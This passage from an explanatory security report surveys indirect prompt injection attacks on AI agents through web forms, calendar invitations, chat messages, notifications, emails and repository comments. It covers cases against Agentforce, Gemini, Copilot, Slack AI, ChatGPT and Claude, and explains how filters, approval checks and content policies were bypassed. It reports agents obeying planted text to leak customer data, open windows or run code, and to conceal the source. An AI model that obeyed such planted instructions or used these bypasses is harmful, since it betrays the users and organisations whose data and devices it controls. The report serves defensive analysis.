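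The researchers then submitted the form as an attacker, claiming to be a business partner who had signed a confidentiality agreement and was finalising a deal. The last agent sent this "partner" the Salesforce contacts. The workflow had already put the customer records next to the planted text, so, unlike in ForcedLeak, the text did not have to make an agent look anything up. The attack also needed no hidden way to send the data out, because the last agent's job was to email people who filled in the form. The workflow read all the submissions every time it ran, so it would probably have read the planted one again in later runs until someone deleted it.

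PromptArmor repeated the test with one of OpenAI's guardrails, a second model that checks text for attacks and can stop the workflow. The researchers placed it just before the last agent and kept the default settings, which required GPT-4.1-mini to be at least 70% confident before flagging an attack. The guardrail let the planted text through. PromptArmor gives no figure for how often this happens.

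More surprisingly, the agent that read the form identified the planted text as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to obey it, according to the part of its reasoning that OpenAI's interface displayed. It still passed the text on word for word, because it considered that part of its normal work. Its caution made little difference because it had no email tool, and the agent that did have one received the same text and obeyed it.

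In *Safety in building agents*, OpenAI calls prompt injection a common and dangerous type of attack. According to PromptArmor, OpenAI advises builders to have a person approve tool calls, use recent models and guardrails, restrict agents' output to a fixed structure, and keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions. PromptArmor deliberately left human approval out of its demonstration because it had seen companies build such workflows without it, and it argues that people build them to avoid having to be involved. It also objects that OpenAI's advice leaves the problem to salespeople who may never have heard of prompt injection. That seems a fair criticism of a tool for people who don't write code. Still, the demonstrated workflow lacked the most obvious safeguard, and a person asked to approve each email might well have noticed a customer list in one.

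### Capsule Security's findings

In April 2026, Capsule Security published two more attacks through forms, both summarised in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). In ShareLeak, the attacker entered text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for company websites and documents. The text could make an agent built in Copilot Studio use its connected actions and email customer data to the attacker. In PipeLeak, the attacker entered text in a public lead form, and an Agentforce agent treated it as trusted instructions and emailed out CRM data.

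PipeLeak shows that blocking one route for leaking data does little to block the others. Salesforce was already removing untrusted web addresses from its agents' answers, but the attack did not rely on them.

Microsoft patched ShareLeak and assigned it CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking. Security Boulevard describes the flaw as patched without that reservation, so Claw Times's claim needs better evidence. For PipeLeak, Claw Times quotes Salesforce as saying that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for confirmation by default before sending email. The confirmation requirement is more useful than the specific fix because it also applies to planted text that Capsule did not try.

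### Comparing the cases

| Case | What started the run | What the agent could read | How data left | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | An employee's question about a lead | CRM records, including other leads' email addresses | An image loaded from an expired domain | Salesforce recovered the domain and restricted web addresses in agents' output |
| Agent Builder workflow | A run of the sales workflow, which read all form submissions | Recent Salesforce leads and contacts | An email from the agent | No specific fix; OpenAI recommends safeguards to builders |
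| ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | Processing of a SharePoint form submission | Customer data | An email from the agent | Microsoft issued a patch |
| PipeLeak (Agentforce) | Processing of a lead form submission | CRM lead data | An email from the agent | Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made confirmation the default for email |
| SalesBleed (Agentforce) | Routine processing of a lead | Account data, such as company names and deal sizes | DNS lookups | Salesforce closed the gap in its control on web addresses |

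Willison's *ForcedLeak* calls that attack a classic "lethal trifecta", his term for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. All five cases fit this description. Salesforce's fixes all addressed how data could leave, and the company has not claimed to have solved prompt injection itself. It called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

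The companies that found these flaws sell products that protect against them. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Capsule published its findings as it launched with $7 million in funding. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) calls ShareLeak critical, but the flaw's official score of 7.5 is rated "high", and "critical" starts at 9. ForcedLeak's score of 9.4 is critical, but Dataconomy (2025) attributes that score to Noma itself.

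The evidence for the flaws themselves is stronger. Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report and changed its product, and Microsoft did the same for ShareLeak. The evidence for Salesforce's reply on PipeLeak is weaker because it is second-hand. All five attacks were demonstrations by researchers. They show that a stranger could have taken the data, but not that anyone did, or how often an attempt would succeed.

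### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Dataconomy described ForcedLeak as the AI era's equivalent of cross-site scripting (XSS), a much older attack on websites. In stored XSS, an attacker types code into a form and the site saves it. When someone else opens a page that includes the saved text, their browser runs the code with their access to the site. Andy Bennett, chief information security officer of Apollo Information Systems, made the same comparison to Infosecurity Magazine, but he described tricking a database, which is closer to SQL injection.

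The comparison with XSS works well for how the attack travels. In both cases, the attacker needs no account, the text waits in the company's own records, and the attack uses the access of whoever opens them. ForcedLeak's last step took place in a browser, and a Content Security Policy is a standard defence against XSS. A company that has dealt with XSS will already be used to asking where the text from each form field ends up, and it now has to include agents among the possible readers.

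The two attacks differ in how they can be prevented. HTML, the language of web pages, has exact rules about what counts as code, so a site can replace the "<" that opens a piece of code with a harmless equivalent, and the browser will display the attacker's code as ordinary text. A developer who does this wherever the saved text appears on a page has largely solved the problem for that page. An injected request for customers' email addresses has no special character to replace, and the model has to interpret the request to handle the enquiry.

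XSS code also has to fit the site it attacks, while Noma's text asked for email addresses in ordinary English and left the agent to work out the query. Browsers normally keep each website's data separate, which limits what XSS code can reach, but in PromptArmor's workflow, text from a Google Form affected what happened to Salesforce data in a Gmail message. XSS is more dependable, though, because a browser runs the same code the same way each time, while a model may follow planted text in one run and ignore it in the next. That inconsistency makes an attack less certain and makes it harder for a company to tell whether a fix has worked.

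### Restricting what a form accepts

Noma chose the Description field for its length, but a 500-character limit would not have stopped the attack. The text Noma planted was only about 400 characters long, roughly 1% of what the field allowed. The limit would also have annoyed customers, because many honest enquiries are longer. Even short fields are not necessarily safe, as the attack on Cline used an issue title. An attacker could also split instructions across several fields or submissions if the agent reads them together.

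Typed fields, which accept only a certain kind of value, give better protection. If visitors must choose one of ten products from a list, an attacker can choose the wrong product but cannot write a sentence. Dates and quantities are similarly safe. Email addresses are less safe because the part before the @ sign has room for a few words. The company's server has to enforce these rules, since an attacker can send data to it without using the web page.

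The same idea can work inside a workflow. If PromptArmor's form-reading agent could have passed on only a product, a company size and a country, each chosen from a fixed list, the planted text could not have reached the agent with the email tool. The text could still have influenced which values the first agent chose. Adding a free-text "comments" field would let planted text through again.

Most companies, though, have the form so that customers can send a message. The contact-form company could ask visitors to choose a subject from a menu and enter an order number, give the agent only those two fields, and leave the message for staff. The agent would be much safer, but it could no longer draft replies to customers' messages.

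Noma recommends checking submissions for injected instructions. A filter might have caught the text in ForcedLeak because it included HTML for an image, which few customers would write. Requests in plain language are harder to filter because honest customers make them all the time, and blocking every request would block most customers. A request for someone else's invoice can look almost identical to a request for one's own, and the wording does not show whether the sender has a right to receive it.

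A company can also have staff read each submission before the agent does. They would probably question a demand for other people's email addresses, but someone in a hurry might believe a supposed partner with a plausible story about a deal. A message that filled Salesforce's Description field would take about half an hour to read. Reading everything first also uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

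Reviewing the agent's actions takes less work, and Salesforce now asks for this by default before an agent sends email. The reviewer has to read the whole message because the recipient may look normal. PromptArmor's agent was supposed to email people who had filled in the form, so only the contents showed that something was wrong.

Such a review protects only the outputs that are held until it is done. At the contact-form company, the summary goes to the staff chat unreviewed. If the chat program loads images automatically from any address, an attacker could use the summary to send out a customer's record, much as Noma used the agent's answer in ForcedLeak.

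## Instructions planted in calendar invitations

Anyone who knows a person's email address can often put text on that person's calendar. The sender of an invitation writes its title and description, and many calendar programs add the event before the recipient has replied. When the recipient asks an AI assistant what is on their calendar today, the assistant reads the sender's text along with the recipient's own appointments.

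People tend to think of a calendar as their own record, whereas a company with a public form expects strangers to fill it in. An event from a stranger also looks much like one the user entered. An assistant that reads a calendar can usually change it too, and often has access to the same person's email. If an owner set an agent to start whenever a new event appears, the sender could choose when it runs. In all the cases below, though, the planted text took effect only after the user asked the assistant for something.

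### How an event title took over Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who has a laptop and the victim's email address but no special expertise in attacking machine-learning models. The attacker sends an invitation or an email, or shares a document, then waits.

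Gemini divided its work between a main model, called the orchestrator, and specialised agents for services such as Google Calendar, Gmail and smart-home devices. A planted event title reached the orchestrator in four steps:

1. The user asked Gemini about upcoming events.
2. The orchestrator started the calendar agent, which fetched the events, including the attacker's.
3. The calendar agent returned a list that contained the attacker's title in full.
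4. The list joined the orchestrator's context window. The title imitated the end of the list and the start of new instructions, and the model followed the rest of it as an order.

Google had already limited this design in two ways. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working text private and passed on only its output. But a calendar agent has to include event titles in its output, so keeping the agents apart could not stop an attack in a title from reaching the orchestrator, which could start all the others.

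Nassi and colleagues sort the possible attacks into five classes. In short-term context poisoning, the planted text changes what Gemini writes during one conversation. Long-term memory poisoning stores an instruction in Gemini's saved information about the user, so it also affects later conversations. In tool misuse, the planted text causes the agent that read it to use its own tools harmfully. Automatic agent invocation activates a different agent, such as the one that controls the home. Automatic app invocation opens another app on the user's phone and works only on Android, where Gemini has permission to do this.

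Using only event titles, the researchers made Gemini read abuse aloud and promote a Kickstarter project. They also made it delete a random calendar event and add false ones. In a home with connected devices, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. On a phone, it opened a web page that started a file download and revealed the user's approximate location through the phone's IP address. It also joined the attacker's Zoom meeting, which then received live video of the user.

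The attacker used two invitations to steal calendar data. One made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and the other made it open that address. The attacker's server recorded the request, which contained six meeting titles.

In their paper, Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe planting the instructions for email theft in the subject line of an email. This contradicts their project page, where they write that they demonstrated every attack with a calendar invitation. The request that reached their server contained the subject of one of the user's emails, so "email theft" sounds a little broader than what they showed.

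### Tying an action to a later reply

In the smart-home and app attacks, Gemini did nothing unusual when the user first asked about the day's events. The attacker had planted a title instructing it to wait and act when the user next said something ordinary, such as "thank you". A chat assistant runs its model again for each new message, with the earlier conversation still in the context window, so the model received the user's thanks together with the attacker's instruction.

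The delay helped the attacker get around Google's limits. The calendar agent could not start the smart-home agent itself, but in the next turn the orchestrator was answering a new message from the user and could start any agent. A check only for a recent user message would have passed, because the user's reply was genuine. That reply determined when the windows opened, although the instruction to open them came only from the attacker.

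An attack of this kind fails if the user never gives the expected reply. Some of the demonstrations avoided that problem by letting almost any English word trigger the attack. Nassi and colleagues call this a "half-click" attack because it requires an action from the victim, but one that many people take several times a day.

One defence they propose is for the assistant to work out its response twice, with and without the outside content, and ask the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. When the user says "Thank you", the assistant would open a window if it had read the planted event and do nothing otherwise, so the difference would be obvious. The method would also interrupt some honest requests, such as asking for directions to the next meeting, where the right action depends on an address that someone else may have written.

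### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The paper counts 14 attack scenarios, and the figures here use that count. Other accounts may give a lower number because the project page opens with a list of nine outcomes. The paper newly demonstrates 11 of the 14. The researchers infer that two more, phishing and a self-spreading worm, would also work. For the last, disinformation stored in Gemini's memory, they rely on earlier research by Johann Rehberger.

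| Scenario | Basis | Risk before defences | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive content | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Spam | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Inferred | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation through memory | Earlier research | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding events | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
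| Switching on the boiler | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Controlling lights | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | Demonstrated | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | Demonstrated | High | Low |
| Streaming video through Zoom | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles | Demonstrated | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing email subjects | Demonstrated | Critical | Medium |
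| Worm | Inferred | Critical | Medium |

The researchers adapted their rating method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They first rate the harm to the user's finances, daily activities, safety and privacy, and take the worst of the four as the attack's impact. They rate an open window as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the user at home, so the overall impact is critical.

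They then score six aspects of the attack from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack, and take the average as its likelihood. By the paper's definitions, a typical invitation attack scores 3 for equipment (a laptop), 2 for expertise (a computing degree), 3 for opportunity (any time), 2 for knowledge (an email address), 3 for preparation (less than a day) and 2 for what the user has to do (something they do often):

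(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A grid then combines likelihood with impact to give the risk.

Ten of the 14 scenarios (71%) rate high or worse, although the paper gives 73%. Its table lists the Zoom attack twice, once delivered by calendar and once by email. Counting both would make 11 out of 15, or 73%, which may explain the paper's figure. If any one of the six scores were a point lower, the attacks would drop to "likely", but the same ten scenarios would still rate high or worse. A larger problem is that none of the scores measures how often Gemini obeys a planted title, so "very likely" here means that the attack is easy to attempt.

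The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of Google adopting five defences together, including stricter separation between agents, the double comparison and user confirmation. The researchers assume that an attacker would then need doctoral-level expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average falls to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One extra point would return all six medium-rated scenarios, including the windows and the Zoom call, to high risk.

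Attackers may not find it so hard. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, praised the research but argued that possible prompt injections are endless and that nobody can yet block them as a class. An attacker who found a new wording by trial and error would not need the processors or the doctorate.

### What Google changed in Gemini

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement printed in the paper, it describes three main changes:

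- Gemini asks for the user's approval before risky operations, including those that involve data in Google Workspace (Gmail, Calendar and related services), other applications or connected devices.
- Gemini detects and removes suspicious web addresses.
- A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, filters out malicious instructions in the content that Gemini reads.

Approval is probably the strongest protection against the physical attacks, because a request to open the windows would look very odd to someone who had only said thank you. It does less against abuse or bad investment advice, where Gemini only writes text. Removing suspicious addresses helps against phishing links and data hidden in a web address. The classifier could stop all of these attacks, but only when it recognises the planted text.

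Google says it reran the researchers' attacks with numerous variations and confirmed the defences worked. Its statement gives no success rates, and trying variations on known attacks is a weaker test than having someone who knows the defences design new attacks. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks against its working products.

### Private meetings copied into a new event

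In January 2026, about seven months after Google's statement, the security company Miggo disclosed another calendar attack on Gemini. The attacker put instructions in an event's description and sent the victim the invitation. When the victim asked an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini summarised all of the victim's meetings for a particular day. It then created a new event with the summary in its description and gave the victim a harmless answer. According to The Hacker News, many companies' calendar settings allowed the attacker to see the new event and read the summary.

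Because people share calendars in both directions, the attacker could use the calendar both to send instructions and to collect data. Gemini read the instructions in the invitation and wrote the data into a new event that the attacker could read. The data never had to leave Google's service. Removing suspicious web addresses would not have helped, since the attack did not need one, and neither would disconnecting Gemini from the victim's email or home devices.

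The text may also have been difficult for a classifier to recognise. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) explains that Gemini reads titles, descriptions, attendees and times to answer routine questions. Users regularly ask it to summarise a day's meetings or create an event. The request was harmful only because it combined these actions and came from someone with no right to see the meetings.

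SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as bypassing Calendar's privacy controls, which might show a colleague only that the victim is busy at three o'clock. Gemini was another confused deputy because it had the victim's access to the event details and copied them into a new event that more people could see. The attacker had to be able to see that new event, which depended on the calendar's settings, so the danger was greatest from colleagues and from partners who could view the calendar.

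Google had fixed the flaw by the time Miggo published it. In Miggo's account, the victim took no action to release the data, which suggests that Gemini had not been asking for approval before it created an event. Approval would help only if the request showed the event's full description and who could read it. If asked only whether to create an event, many people would agree without much thought.

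### Similar attacks on ChatGPT, Comet and Claude

Other assistants had the same weakness. In September 2025, Eito Miyamura, founder of the security company EdisonWatch, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT days after OpenAI expanded its support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to other services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* reports that a crafted invitation could make ChatGPT steal the user's email. According to Dataconomy (2025), the victim did not have to accept the invitation and only had to ask ChatGPT for something routine, such as checking the calendar. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* adds that the user must already have connected ChatGPT to their Google services.

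Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet, a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in agent. After the user asked Comet to accept a meeting, the attacker obtained the contents of a file on the user's computer. Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and changed the browser's code to stop the agent from opening local files, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February 2026 that this worked. The block does not depend on detecting planted text. Zenity also used a malicious invitation to take over an account on 1Password, a password manager. The Decoder reports that both companies released fixes but that users had to turn some of them on, which left the default configuration exposed.

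Anthropic took a different view of a report about Claude. Claude Desktop can use extensions, which are small MCP programs that run on the user's computer. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX showed that a calendar event could lead Claude to download code and run it through one of these extensions. The researchers asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it". One event contained plain instructions to download and run the code, and Claude followed them. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX objects that nothing stopped text from a calendar, which outsiders can write to, from reaching a tool with full control of the computer.

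Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the victim must have deliberately installed the tools and allowed them to run without permission prompts. The company recommends the same caution as with any third-party software. Roy Paz of LayerX replied that people must give these tools deep access to sensitive data to benefit from them, but that AI companies do not consider themselves responsible if that data is compromised. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure each part.

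Anthropic's point about permission explains why no confirmation appeared. LayerX described the attack as needing "no confirmation prompt" but left out the user's earlier choice about permissions. LayerX itself assigned the maximum severity rating of 10. The request to "take care of it" was unusually broad, and if the user had written the event as a list of tasks, they might have wanted the code to run.

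Still, the comparison with installing third-party software does not quite fit. A careful user could check that neither the calendar connection nor the code-running extension was malicious and still be open to this attack, because the danger comes from using them together. Users who let an extension run code without asking each time presumably mean code for their own purposes. Few would expect that permission to extend to anyone who can send them an invitation. Anthropic could keep the permission for requests that users type and require new approval when the instructions come from a calendar event, although Claude would then have to track where each instruction came from.

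### Adding invitations only after a reply

Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the invitation email. Captain (2026), in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, recommends the last option, which is under "Event settings" in the web version.

The middle setting stops strangers, but an attacker may be someone the victim knows. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse or boss trying to find out where the victim is, and a former friend planning a burglary. Earlier contact by email or calendar may be enough to make a sender "known". Google also warns that this setting can reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts, which may discourage some people from using it. Nassi and colleagues think most people keep the default, though they offer no figures.

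Requiring the recipient to reply before a stranger's event is added to the calendar gives better protection. If the recipient ignores the invitation, an assistant that looks only at the calendar will not read it. This would have stopped the calendar attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT unless the victim had replied to the invitation.

The stricter setting is somewhat less convenient. Captain notes that flights, tickets and work meetings appear on people's calendars because of automatic addition, and admits to being annoyed when a website doesn't offer it. With the stricter setting, a colleague's invitation does not reserve the time until the recipient answers, so a busy person could miss a meeting or book two at once.

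The setting also leaves the invitation email in the inbox, where an assistant with access to email can read it. The setting would not have stopped the attack on Comet, which began when the user asked the agent to accept the meeting, because the agent had to read the invitation before accepting it.

Removing a malicious email does not necessarily remove the event it created. Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reports that email security companies have seen a sharp increase in attacks through malicious invitations. TechSpot's *PSA* carries a similar warning from one of them, Sublime Security, about phishing that gets past email filters through work calendars. These companies sell protection against such attacks. Phishing is also aimed at people, so the increase does not show that criminals are planting instructions for AI assistants. The reports still show that attackers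 already send malicious invitations in large numbers and that a company's email filter may not keep them off its calendars.

A more lasting difficulty is that people need to meet outsiders. If a support manager accepts a call with a supplier, the supplier has usually written the title, agenda and joining instructions, and can often edit them after she accepts. Accepting shows that she intends to attend, but it doesn't give the supplier authority to instruct her assistant or show that the supplier's account is secure. The assistant can find her a free hour using only the start and end times of her meetings, which have no room for an instruction, but to prepare her for the call it has to read what the supplier wrote.

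## Instructions planted in chats, notifications, emails and comments

A company doesn't expect its contact form or calendar to deliver orders for an agent, but people normally direct an agent by messaging it, as OpenClaw's owners do. The same request from someone else would look identical. A filter that blocked orders would be useless for messages, because most legitimate messages to an agent are orders.

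The agent therefore depends on sender lists and webhook checks to identify who sent each message. Many agents also read messages from people who have no right to direct them, and checking the sender of the triggering message does not filter those out.

### Several speakers in one context

When someone asks an agent a question in a group chat, the agent often needs the earlier messages to understand it. The software can put the recent conversation into the context window with a name in front of each message, so that a support manager's request, a temporary worker's suggestion and a supplier's question form one sequence of text. The names are text too, so a member could write a message containing a line that looks like it came from the manager. The chat platform records which account posted each message. The software around the model can use that record to limit what a run may do, but it can't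 guarantee that the model will distinguish between the speakers.

A company can set up a group-chat bot in several ways:

| Design | Who can start a run | Whose words reach the run |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every message | Anyone who can post | Everyone's |
| Answers when someone mentions it | Anyone who can post and types its name | Those of the person who mentioned it, and of anyone whose messages it reads for background |
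| Answers only its owner but reads everyone | The owner | Everyone's |

A bot that answers every message may treat a passing remark, such as "someone should delete those old records", as a request. Requiring people to mention the bot by name prevents most of these accidents and saves money, but it does not stop an attacker, who can also type the name.

Having the bot answer only its owner prevents unauthorised invocation if the sender check works, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection. Another member of the chat can post an instruction, which the bot will read when the owner asks it to summarise the discussion. If the owner replies only "go ahead" to a colleague's proposal, the colleague can also edit the proposal before the bot reads it, changing what the owner appears to have approved.

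A bot that read only its owner's messages and whatever the owner quotes would be much harder to mislead, but it couldn't summarise a discussion, which is one of the main reasons to add a bot to a group. Reading everyone's messages also affects people who never chose to use the bot. Splunk's *When AI Joins the Chat* advises organisations to find out whether one person's decision to enable an assistant puts other members' messages and documents at risk.

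The bot's replies can leak data as well. Slack and Discord fetch any web address that someone posts to show a title and a preview image. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that these previews can leak data just as automatically loaded images can. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, and the contact-form company should do this for the summaries its agent posts in the staff chat.

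### Slack AI in 2024

Only the user can start Slack AI, but it answers their questions from messages that many other people in the workspace have written. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how one member of a workspace could use Slack AI to obtain a secret from another member's private channel.

The victim had saved an API key, a secret that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both messages into one context window. It then followed the attacker's instruction and replied with a false error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link would send the key to the attacker.

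The victim did not have to join or even see the attacker's channel. Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, so nothing in the answer showed that someone else's message had affected it. In a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. Users can't rely on citations to reveal an attack if the attacker's channel is cited only some of the time.

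Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that letting every member search public channels was "intended behavior". Its access controls had worked as intended, because the victim was allowed to read both messages. But the reply did not address the fault, which was that the attacker's message could determine what happened to the victim's key.

Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* focuses more on data theft. Both descriptions are fair, though the attacker needed an account in the workspace and the victim had to click a link.

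On 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI began to use uploaded files and connected drives in its answers. The change may have removed the need for an account, because an outsider could hide an instruction in a PDF and hope that an employee would upload it. PromptArmor thought such an attack was very likely to work but had finished its tests before the change.

### Notifications that Gemini read aloud

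Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, one of the researchers behind the calendar attacks on Gemini, next looked for a way to attack it through text messages. On Android, Gemini can read out a user's notifications, which often include the text of new messages, so anyone who can make a notification appear on the phone can put text into Gemini's context window. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) lists WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram and Messenger among the possible routes.

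The planted text took effect when the user asked Gemini to check their notifications. In the simplest attack, Yair made Gemini announce a false message from the victim's manager, asking the victim to upload research documents to a particular folder. In another version, Gemini attributed the false message to the first real sender it found among the notifications, so an attacker could send the same text to many people without knowing any of their contacts. Victims are likely to hear the message while driving or otherwise unable to look at their phone, so they have little chance to check it.

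Making Gemini act was harder because, after the calendar research, Google had blocked planted instructions that told Gemini to wait for the user to say something like "thanks" before opening a window. Gemini refused every time Yair tried this. He then found that it would open the window if it first asked the user whether to do so and the user said yes. He inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output. This is plausible, but Google has not described the check.

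Yair got past it with a method he calls "Fake Context Alignment". The planted text made Gemini ask permission for the harmful action in a way the user would miss, then ask a harmless question to which the user would probably say yes. In one version, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked an ordinary question in English. A user who knew no Chinese might think the first question was a glitch. In another, Gemini displayed the question about the window as the text of a link, which its voice feature did not read aloud. Yair's final version combined the two.

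With these methods, Yair opened windows and made a phone join a Zoom meeting with its camera on. He also stored a false name in Gemini's memory and scheduled a daily reading of the user's messages, so the effects could outlast the conversation. The Zoom attack had to get past another of Google's new defences, a check of web addresses against a list of unsafe sites. Yair used an address that passed the check and then redirected the phone to Zoom. He simulated the redirect by changing the test phone's settings so that SafeBreach's own domain led to a local server. Gemini followed the redirect in this test, but a real attacker would also have needed a domain that Google considered safe. Yair says most domains reach that status after hosting a harmless site for a while.

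SafeBreach reported the attacks on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* adds that Google made the fix on its servers. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. SafeBreach gives no success rates for its methods, so it is hard to tell how reliably they worked before the fix.

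The classifier deals with the planted text, but the attack also exposed a weakness in asking for approval, because a user may say "yes" without hearing or understanding the question. The phone's software could write the question itself, name the action in the user's own language and read it aloud. Planted text could then still make Gemini request an action, but it couldn't disguise what the user was approving.

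### EchoLeak and the unopened email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. Like the attack on Slack AI, an early attack on Copilot still needed the victim to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

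EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim Security found in January 2025, did not require the victim to click anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attacker only had to send an email, which the victim did not need to open.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it searches for passages related to a question and adds them to the context window before answering. The results could include any email in the victim's mailbox, so the attacker needed the malicious email to come up often.

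Many such systems convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. Aim's researchers therefore wrote a long email that repeated the same instructions under headings such as staff onboarding, common HR questions and leave. If the system split the email into passages, each could match a different question. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so this explanation is partly a guess, but Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

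The email also had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions as though they were for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

Getting the data out took several more steps:

1. The email told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context window and add it to a web address in its answer.
2. Copilot normally removed links to outside websites. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but missed another in which the address appears on a separate line.
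3. The researchers used an image in place of a link, so that the browser would request the address without a click.
4. The browser's Content Security Policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed Microsoft Teams. A Teams service would fetch any address it received, so the researchers sent the request through Teams to their own server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

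Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Like other "zero-click" attacks, EchoLeak took effect only when the victim asked a suitable question. Ravia therefore goes a little too far in saying that it relied on no specific user behaviour, although an employee who used Copilot regularly might well have asked such a question.

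Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from a working AI product, but only researchers are known to have used it, and they had already stolen data from other products in similar ways. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak added a way to get past several defences in a row without the victim opening or clicking anything.

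Ravia describes what amounts to another confused deputy problem and argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to information from inside it. Reddy and Gujral similarly recommend keeping outside email apart from internal documents, and mention reports that Microsoft added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's searches. Excluding them would have stopped EchoLeak, but would also prevent Copilot from comparing a supplier's quotation with the company's budget.

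Fixing the browser's part of the attack would not protect an agent that visits web pages itself. In ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, an email contained hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and can read Gmail, to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request came from the Deep Research service, so the victim's browser and their employer's monitoring might have no record of it. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

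### Comments that start coding agents

The maintainers of a public repository can have GitHub run a workflow (a series of automated steps on a temporary computer) whenever anyone opens an issue or comments on one. A workflow that includes an agent needs a key for the model and often a token that lets the agent add labels or post replies. Maintainers store these as secrets, which GitHub supplies when the workflow runs.

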